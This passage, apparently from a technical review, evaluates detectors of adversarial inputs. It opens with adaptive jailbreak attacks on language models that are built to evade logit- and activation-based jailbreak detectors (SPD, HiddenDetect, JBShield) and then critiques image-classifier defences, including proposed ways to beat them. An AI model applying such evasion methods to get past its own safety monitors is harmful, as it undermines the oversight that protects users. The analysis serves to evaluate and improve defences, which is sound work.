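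They suggest that a harmful answer is inherently unnatural for the model, so forcing it to look natural may be nearly impossible. Matching is probably harder for language models than for image classifiers. Logit mimicry on CIFAR-10 had to match only ten logits and could adjust 3,072 pixel values continuously. A jailbreak has to steer tens of thousands of logits by swapping whole tokens, and each swap changes both parts of the loss abruptly.

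Their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. The outputs for individual harmless prompts had KL divergences from the average of between 0.03 and 0.62, and the ordinary attacks fell within that range, between 0.2 and 0.5. By this measure, successful jailbreaks already looked normal, and the added term required them to be closer to the average than many harmless prompts are.

The two parts of the loss also conflict by construction. The attack is meant to make the model begin its answer with a particular token, ideally with a probability of one, while a KL divergence of zero would give that token only its average probability. Suppose the average is 10%. An output that gives the token 50% and scales down all the others equally has a divergence of 0.37 with the average as the reference, which is still within the harmless range. Such a compromise is possible in principle, but minimizing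 a fixed sum of the two terms may not reach it. After about 200 steps, both losses in the example began to oscillate, which can happen when reducing one increases the other, as in some joint attacks on image classifiers and their detectors.

The test covered the whole set of behaviours, but it used only one model, one objective and one search method. It also left out the detector, SPD, and reported only the two losses, so even a successful attack would not have shown that SPD could be evaded.

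### Later evaluations

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this type of search can succeed against other detectors. The paper added a detector-specific penalty to GCG and tested the attack on smaller versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. One target, HiddenDetect, compares the model's internal values with a direction associated with refusals. With HiddenDetect's threshold set for 5% false positives, the attack both got a harmful answer and escaped detection in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

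Discrete search on Llama 2 can therefore satisfy a second condition. The comparison with the KL test is loose, however, because moving away from the refusal direction probably helps a jailbreak anyway, whereas the KL term works against the attack. Zhang and colleagues also report that their detector, which follows a prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna.

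Another defence, JBShield, illustrates why a failed attack is not reliable evidence of robustness. Its developers had reported that no adaptive attack succeeded against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that the standard search failed against JBShield too, but that attacks with a different objective could evade it. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) finds more generally that the measured strength of an attack depends on the defence, the set of attacks tried and the evaluation budget. It also treats the first token as informative but insufficient to describe the whole answer, which limits what either SPD or an attack on its features can establish.

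Newer detectors have not settled the question. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports higher F1 scores than SPD, 0.82 against 0.78 on one set of prompts and 0.98 against 0.90 on SPD's own data, but describes the comparison as supporting evidence and not a full head-to-head test. *SelfGrader* (2026) also detects jailbreaks from token logits. Some of the attacks it calls adaptive adjust to feedback from the target model, which is different from being designed to pass the detector.

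The KL test's objective therefore explains its failure better than any proven barrier to matching does. This is still an inference, because the successful attacks on HiddenDetect and JBShield worked on internal values, and no one appears to have published a stronger attempt to match a chat model's output logits while jailbreaking it.

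## Robust classifiers and the limits of detection

An attacker can easily imitate a normal output on an ordinary image classifier because a small perturbation can change its logits a lot. A defender can train the classifier to resist such perturbations, which makes normal outputs harder to imitate and so helps the detector. There is also a mathematical limit on how much protection a detector can add to a classifier.

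### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resistant. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the classifier's weights $\theta$ to minimise its loss under the worst permitted perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

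As in the detector training described earlier, PGD approximates the inner maximum. After PGD perturbs a batch of images, the training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled about 87% of unaltered images and about 46% of images perturbed by PGD with a limit of 8/255.

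Adversarial training requires a strong attack. Many papers claim that their defence works better when combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples against the new defence, the classifier doesn't learn to resist them.

Adversarial training also changes what a classifier's internal values represent. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of one image until the network's internal values matched those for a second image. The result could still look like the first image if the network was ordinary, but it came to look like the second if the network was adversarially trained. A small perturbation was therefore not enough to copy another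 image's representation in the adversarially trained network.

Tramèr and colleagues inferred that logit matching would probably fail on robust networks. For some images, this follows from the definition of robustness. Logits typical of class B would give the label B, so if no perturbation within the limit can make the classifier output B, none can produce those logits.

On other images, the attacker can change the label but may not be able to reach a normal margin. In the simplified linear case, a perturbation of size $r$ gives the target a margin of $g r - m_0$. If the starting margin $m_0$ is 2.42 and the largest permitted perturbation shifts the logit difference by 3 units, the attack ends with a margin of 0.58, which a detector can recognise as low. With a shift of at least 4.84 units, the attack can reach a margin of 2.42 and look normal. Adversarial training reduces $g$ relative to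 $m_0$, so more images fall into the range where a detector is useful.

Two results described earlier give this inference some indirect support. Yun and colleagues' weighted attack usually failed when the classifier was adversarially trained, and Malinin and Gales's swapped-output attack had less success against adversarially trained Prior Networks than against other networks. Neither attack copied the logits of a normal image, so neither tests the inference directly.

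### Training the classifier to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training trains a classifier to predict the correct label with full confidence everywhere within the perturbation limit. It doesn't constrain predictions beyond the limit, where the classifier may be confidently wrong. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) instead trains the classifier to be uncertain on adversarial examples. The defender then rejects any input with low confidence.

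During training, the attack looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability. The classifier then learns to output a mixture of the correct answer and a uniform distribution on the attacked image:

$$\lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here $e_y$ gives the true label a probability of one, and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponent $\rho$ controls how quickly confidence should fall as the perturbation grows. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the formula gives these targets for the true label.

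| Perturbation, as a share of the limit | Weight $\lambda$ | Target probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

The targets are close to uniform for most of the distance to the limit. Stutz and colleagues expected the classifier's confidence to stay low if an attack continued in the same direction, beyond the perturbations used in training. A confidence threshold would then catch these larger attacks too.

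The training is meant to leave no confidently misclassified images within the attacker's reach, so this defence, unlike an ordinary confidence threshold, does not rely on the attacker stopping early. It should therefore be tested with attacks that maximise confidence in the wrong label, and Stutz and colleagues developed several. For each type of perturbation, they ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result for each image. They set the confidence threshold to keep 99% of the normal images that the classifier labelled correctly.

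The method used only L-infinity perturbations in training. Its main benefit over ordinary adversarial training was greater robustness to unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, including L2, L1 and L0 attacks and attacks that alter only a frame around the image. It also kept more accuracy on normal images. However, it had no advantage on CIFAR-10 at the perturbation limit used in training, where many attacks still produced a confident wrong label.

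Such a classifier is hard to test thoroughly. Where its output is nearly uniform, a small change to the image hardly affects any probability, so the gradient may be of little use to an attacker. The many restarts reduce the risk that the attacks got stuck, but don't eliminate it.

### What a perfect detector would imply

Florian Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large as those the detector handles.

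Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector, which either labels an input or rejects it. The classifier $f$ is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label $y$ and every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is either labeled $y$ or rejected. The new classifier $g$ never rejects an input. Given an image $\hat{x}$, it searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and outputs the label $f$ assigns to that image.

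The proof takes three steps. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$.

1. The search can always succeed, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it.
2. Every image in the search is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ by the triangle inequality.
3. At that distance, $f$ either rejects an image or labels it $y$. Whichever accepted image the search finds, its label is therefore correct.

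A similar argument works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the point halfway between the original and attacked images is within $\varepsilon/2$ of each. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the detector accepts the attacked image only if its label is also correct. With unlimited computation, the option to reject inputs would therefore increase the perturbation size a defense can withstand by exactly a factor of two.

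A perturbation of up to 4/255 allows nine brightness levels for most of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values. The search would require a vast amount of computation, since it would cover about $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr offers the result as a way to check claims about detectors, not to build classifiers.

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate, and its detector rejects 5% of normal images and lets attacks through on 1% of images at a limit of 8/255. Even if these failures never overlap, the system is robust on at least 89% of images, and the reduction then gives a classifier with at least that accuracy under any attack at 4/255. This classifier would be more accurate under attack than Madry and colleagues' classifier was on unaltered images.

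Tramèr applied the same reasoning to 13 published detectors. The results claimed for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, although it would be impractical to use. Such claims could be correct, but a weak evaluation is usually the more likely explanation, as it was for the noise test of Roth and colleagues.

The reduction applies only to claims about every perturbation within the limit. A detector that catches the output of one attack program may be useful without implying anything about robust classification. The reduction also leaves open whether detection is easier with realistic computing resources, since a fast detector could exist even if every classifier of matching robustness were too slow to use. It doesn't rule out partial success either, such as a detector that stops a third of adaptive attacks.

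### KoALA and its two predictions

Some recent detectors have proofs of their own. *KoALA* replaces the last layer of a classifier with two predictions and flags an input if they disagree. Both predictions use the embedding $p$, a list of the network's internal values scaled to be positive and add up to one. The detector also stores a prototype $c$ for each class, which for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is the average embedding of the training images in that class.

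The first prediction is the class whose prototype has the smallest KL divergence from the embedding, $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)$. Unlike in the attacks described earlier, the divergence here compares internal values and not class probabilities. The second prediction uses a version of the L0 distance that counts the coordinates with an unusually large difference:

$$L_0(c,p) = \#\big\{i : |c_i - p_i| > \tau\,\mu(c,p)\big\}$$

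Here $\mu(c,p)$ is the average difference over all coordinates, and the experiments use $\tau = 0.75$. KoALA's developers reason that an attacker with a limited budget can make small changes to many coordinates or large changes to a few, and they expect the two to affect the predictions differently.

Their theorem assumes that the embeddings and prototypes have positive coordinates that sum to one, and that both predictions give the true class on clean images. It also assumes that the attack can move the embedding only a limited distance and can change no coordinate by more than 3/16 of its original value. Under these assumptions, they claim that if the prototypes of the true and wrong classes differ enough in at least one coordinate, no attack can make both predictions give the wrong class.

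The proof first finds a direction in which the embedding must move to change the KL prediction. It then shows that changing the L0 prediction requires a minimum movement in a certain number of coordinates. The last step is to look for a value of $\tau$ at which the second requirement uses so much of the budget that the attack can't meet the first.

The last part of the argument shows that a suitable $\tau$ can exist only if the prototypes are far enough apart, but the theorem requires the converse, that a suitable $\tau$ exists whenever they are far enough apart. An invented example shows why this matters. Let the prototypes be (0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25) for A and (0.10, 0.40, 0.25, 0.25) for B.

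| Embedding | KL, A's prototype | KL, B's prototype | L0, A's prototype | L0, B's prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.16, 0.34, 0.33, 0.17) | 0.034 | 0.045 | 2 | 4 |
| Attacked, (0.14, 0.36, 0.33, 0.17) | 0.044 | 0.036 | 4 | 2 |

Both predictions choose A for the clean embedding and B for the attacked one, so the detector accepts the attack. No coordinate changes by more than 1/8 of its value, and the other assumptions hold. The prototypes differ by 0.10 in the first coordinate, while the proof's formula requires a difference of only about 0.02. The theorem therefore does not provide the certainty its developers claim. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so the example doesn't show how often the detector misses such attacks in practice.

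They tested the theorem with PGD on 5,000 images from each of two datasets. The next table separates the images that met the theorem's condition from the rest. Its last two columns give the share of attacked images that the detector either flagged or still labelled correctly.

| Dataset and limit | Images meeting the condition | Handled, condition met | Handled, condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|
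| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,345 | 100% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 2,967 | 100% | 45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2/255 | 510 | 100% | 84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 556 | 100% | 80% |

The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. On Tiny-ImageNet, more images met the condition when the perturbation limit doubled, although a larger limit should make the condition harder to meet. The formula depends on the class the attack reached and the size of the change it made to the embedding. The developers therefore probably checked the condition only for the example PGD found, and it might not hold for a different attack on the same image.

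Counting correctly labelled images as detections also affects the headline results. KoALA+, an extended version that gives each class extra coordinates to identify it, had 97% recall on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When the developers counted only flagged images as detections, it detected 71% of PGD attacks and 69% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on images it had accepted and labelled correctly before the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the basic version flagged or mislabelled 44% of clean images.

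The paper plots how an attack on both measurements changes the embedding, but it reports no detection rate for that attack. Such an attack would be straightforward to run. L0 counts have no useful gradient, but an attacker could use the smooth approximation that the developers substitute for them during training.

Feature matching would go further. If an attacker makes the embedding equal to that of a clean image of B, both predictions will be B by the theorem's fourth assumption. Only the limits on how far the embedding can move rule out this attack. An ordinary network doesn't enforce those limits, because small pixel changes can produce large changes in its internal values. The guarantee therefore needs an encoder that is already robust, but KoALA fine-tunes its encoder only on clean images.

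### Prime quantization

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) also compares two views of the same image, the classifier's embedding and a copy in which every pixel value is rounded to a prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. To round a value between 0 and 1, the detector multiplies it by $10^k$, drops the decimals, moves to the neighbouring prime in the chosen direction and divides by $10^k$. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

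The detector then finds the training images nearest to the input in each space. A normal image's neighbours in the embedding space mostly share its class, while its neighbours in the prime space come from an almost random mix of classes. The detector measures the mismatch between the two groups of neighbours with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which can compare points in different spaces because it uses the distances within each group. A support vector machine uses this and other measurements to decide whether the input is adversarial.

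In the theory, a change to a single pixel alters its rounded value only if the change is large enough to cross a prime. With $k = 4$, the largest change that rounding can remove is about 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level, so most attacks change the rounded image as well as the embedding.

For whole neighbourhoods, Kaul and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared mismatch for a clean image and a lower bound for an attacked one:

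$$\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{clean}} \le 4\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)(U_Z + U_P)^2, \qquad \mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{adv}} \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(\gamma - D,\, 0)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of neighbours, and $U_Z$ and $U_P$ are upper limits on the distances from a clean image to its neighbours in the embedding and prime spaces. The attacked image's neighbours in the embedding space form a near group and a far group, separated by a gap $\gamma$. The far group contains a fraction $\theta$ of the neighbours. $D$ is the largest distance between neighbours in the prime space.

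Detection is certain only if the lower bound exceeds the upper one. With many neighbours and the most favourable split, $\theta = 1/2$, this requires

$$\gamma > D + 2.83\,(U_Z + U_P)$$

When the bounds overlap, the theorem defines the separation between the two cases as zero, so it gives no guarantee. Kaul and colleagues illustrate the result with a gap of 3.57, but two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 at every pixel value are 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Unless Kaul and colleagues rescale distances in the prime space, neighbours that differ this much make the lower bound zero.

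The assumptions about the attack are also a problem. One assumption limits how far a perturbation moves the embedding on average, but a guarantee of detection needs a minimum distance. Another result assumes that the attacked image keeps exactly the same nearest neighbours in the embedding space, yet the detector is supposed to work because a successful attack moves the image into a different class's neighbourhood. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on explicit assumptions and cover only local neighbourhoods, but the detector also uses measurements based on the whole dataset. In their tests, the local or global measurements alone reached 65% to 83%, while the two together reached 97% to 98%.

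On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate against 12 of the 13 attacks that ignored it. Its accuracy against the other, Gaussian blur, was 85.7% because blur distorts both spaces in similar ways. Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits. These attackers tried to reduce the mismatch across many possible keys, which lowered the detection rate to between 84% and 90%.

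Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to have a secret key, but this key hides very little. With $k = 4$, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so changing a secret bit moves a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness level. An attacker without the key can use the original pixel values as a close approximation to the rounded image.

Tramèr's reduction also applies to detectors that use a secret key. Suppose that for every permitted perturbation, the detector either catches the attack or leaves the label correct under most keys, and that it accepts the clean image under most keys. A detector that tries all the keys and follows the majority would then resist every permitted perturbation without needing a secret. A proof of near-perfect detection with random keys would therefore also imply that a highly robust, though impractical, classifier exists.

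It may also have been a mistake for the adaptive attack to minimise the mismatch between the two spaces. Normal images have a mismatch too, because their neighbours share a class in the embedding space but not in the prime space, so an attacker should imitate that normal mismatch instead. Feature matching offers a way to do this. If the attacked image has the embedding of a real image of B, its neighbours in the embedding space will be those of a normal B, and its neighbours in the prime space will have mixed classes. If the classifier allows such a match within the perturbation limit, the detector would have little basis for separating the attacked image from normal ones.
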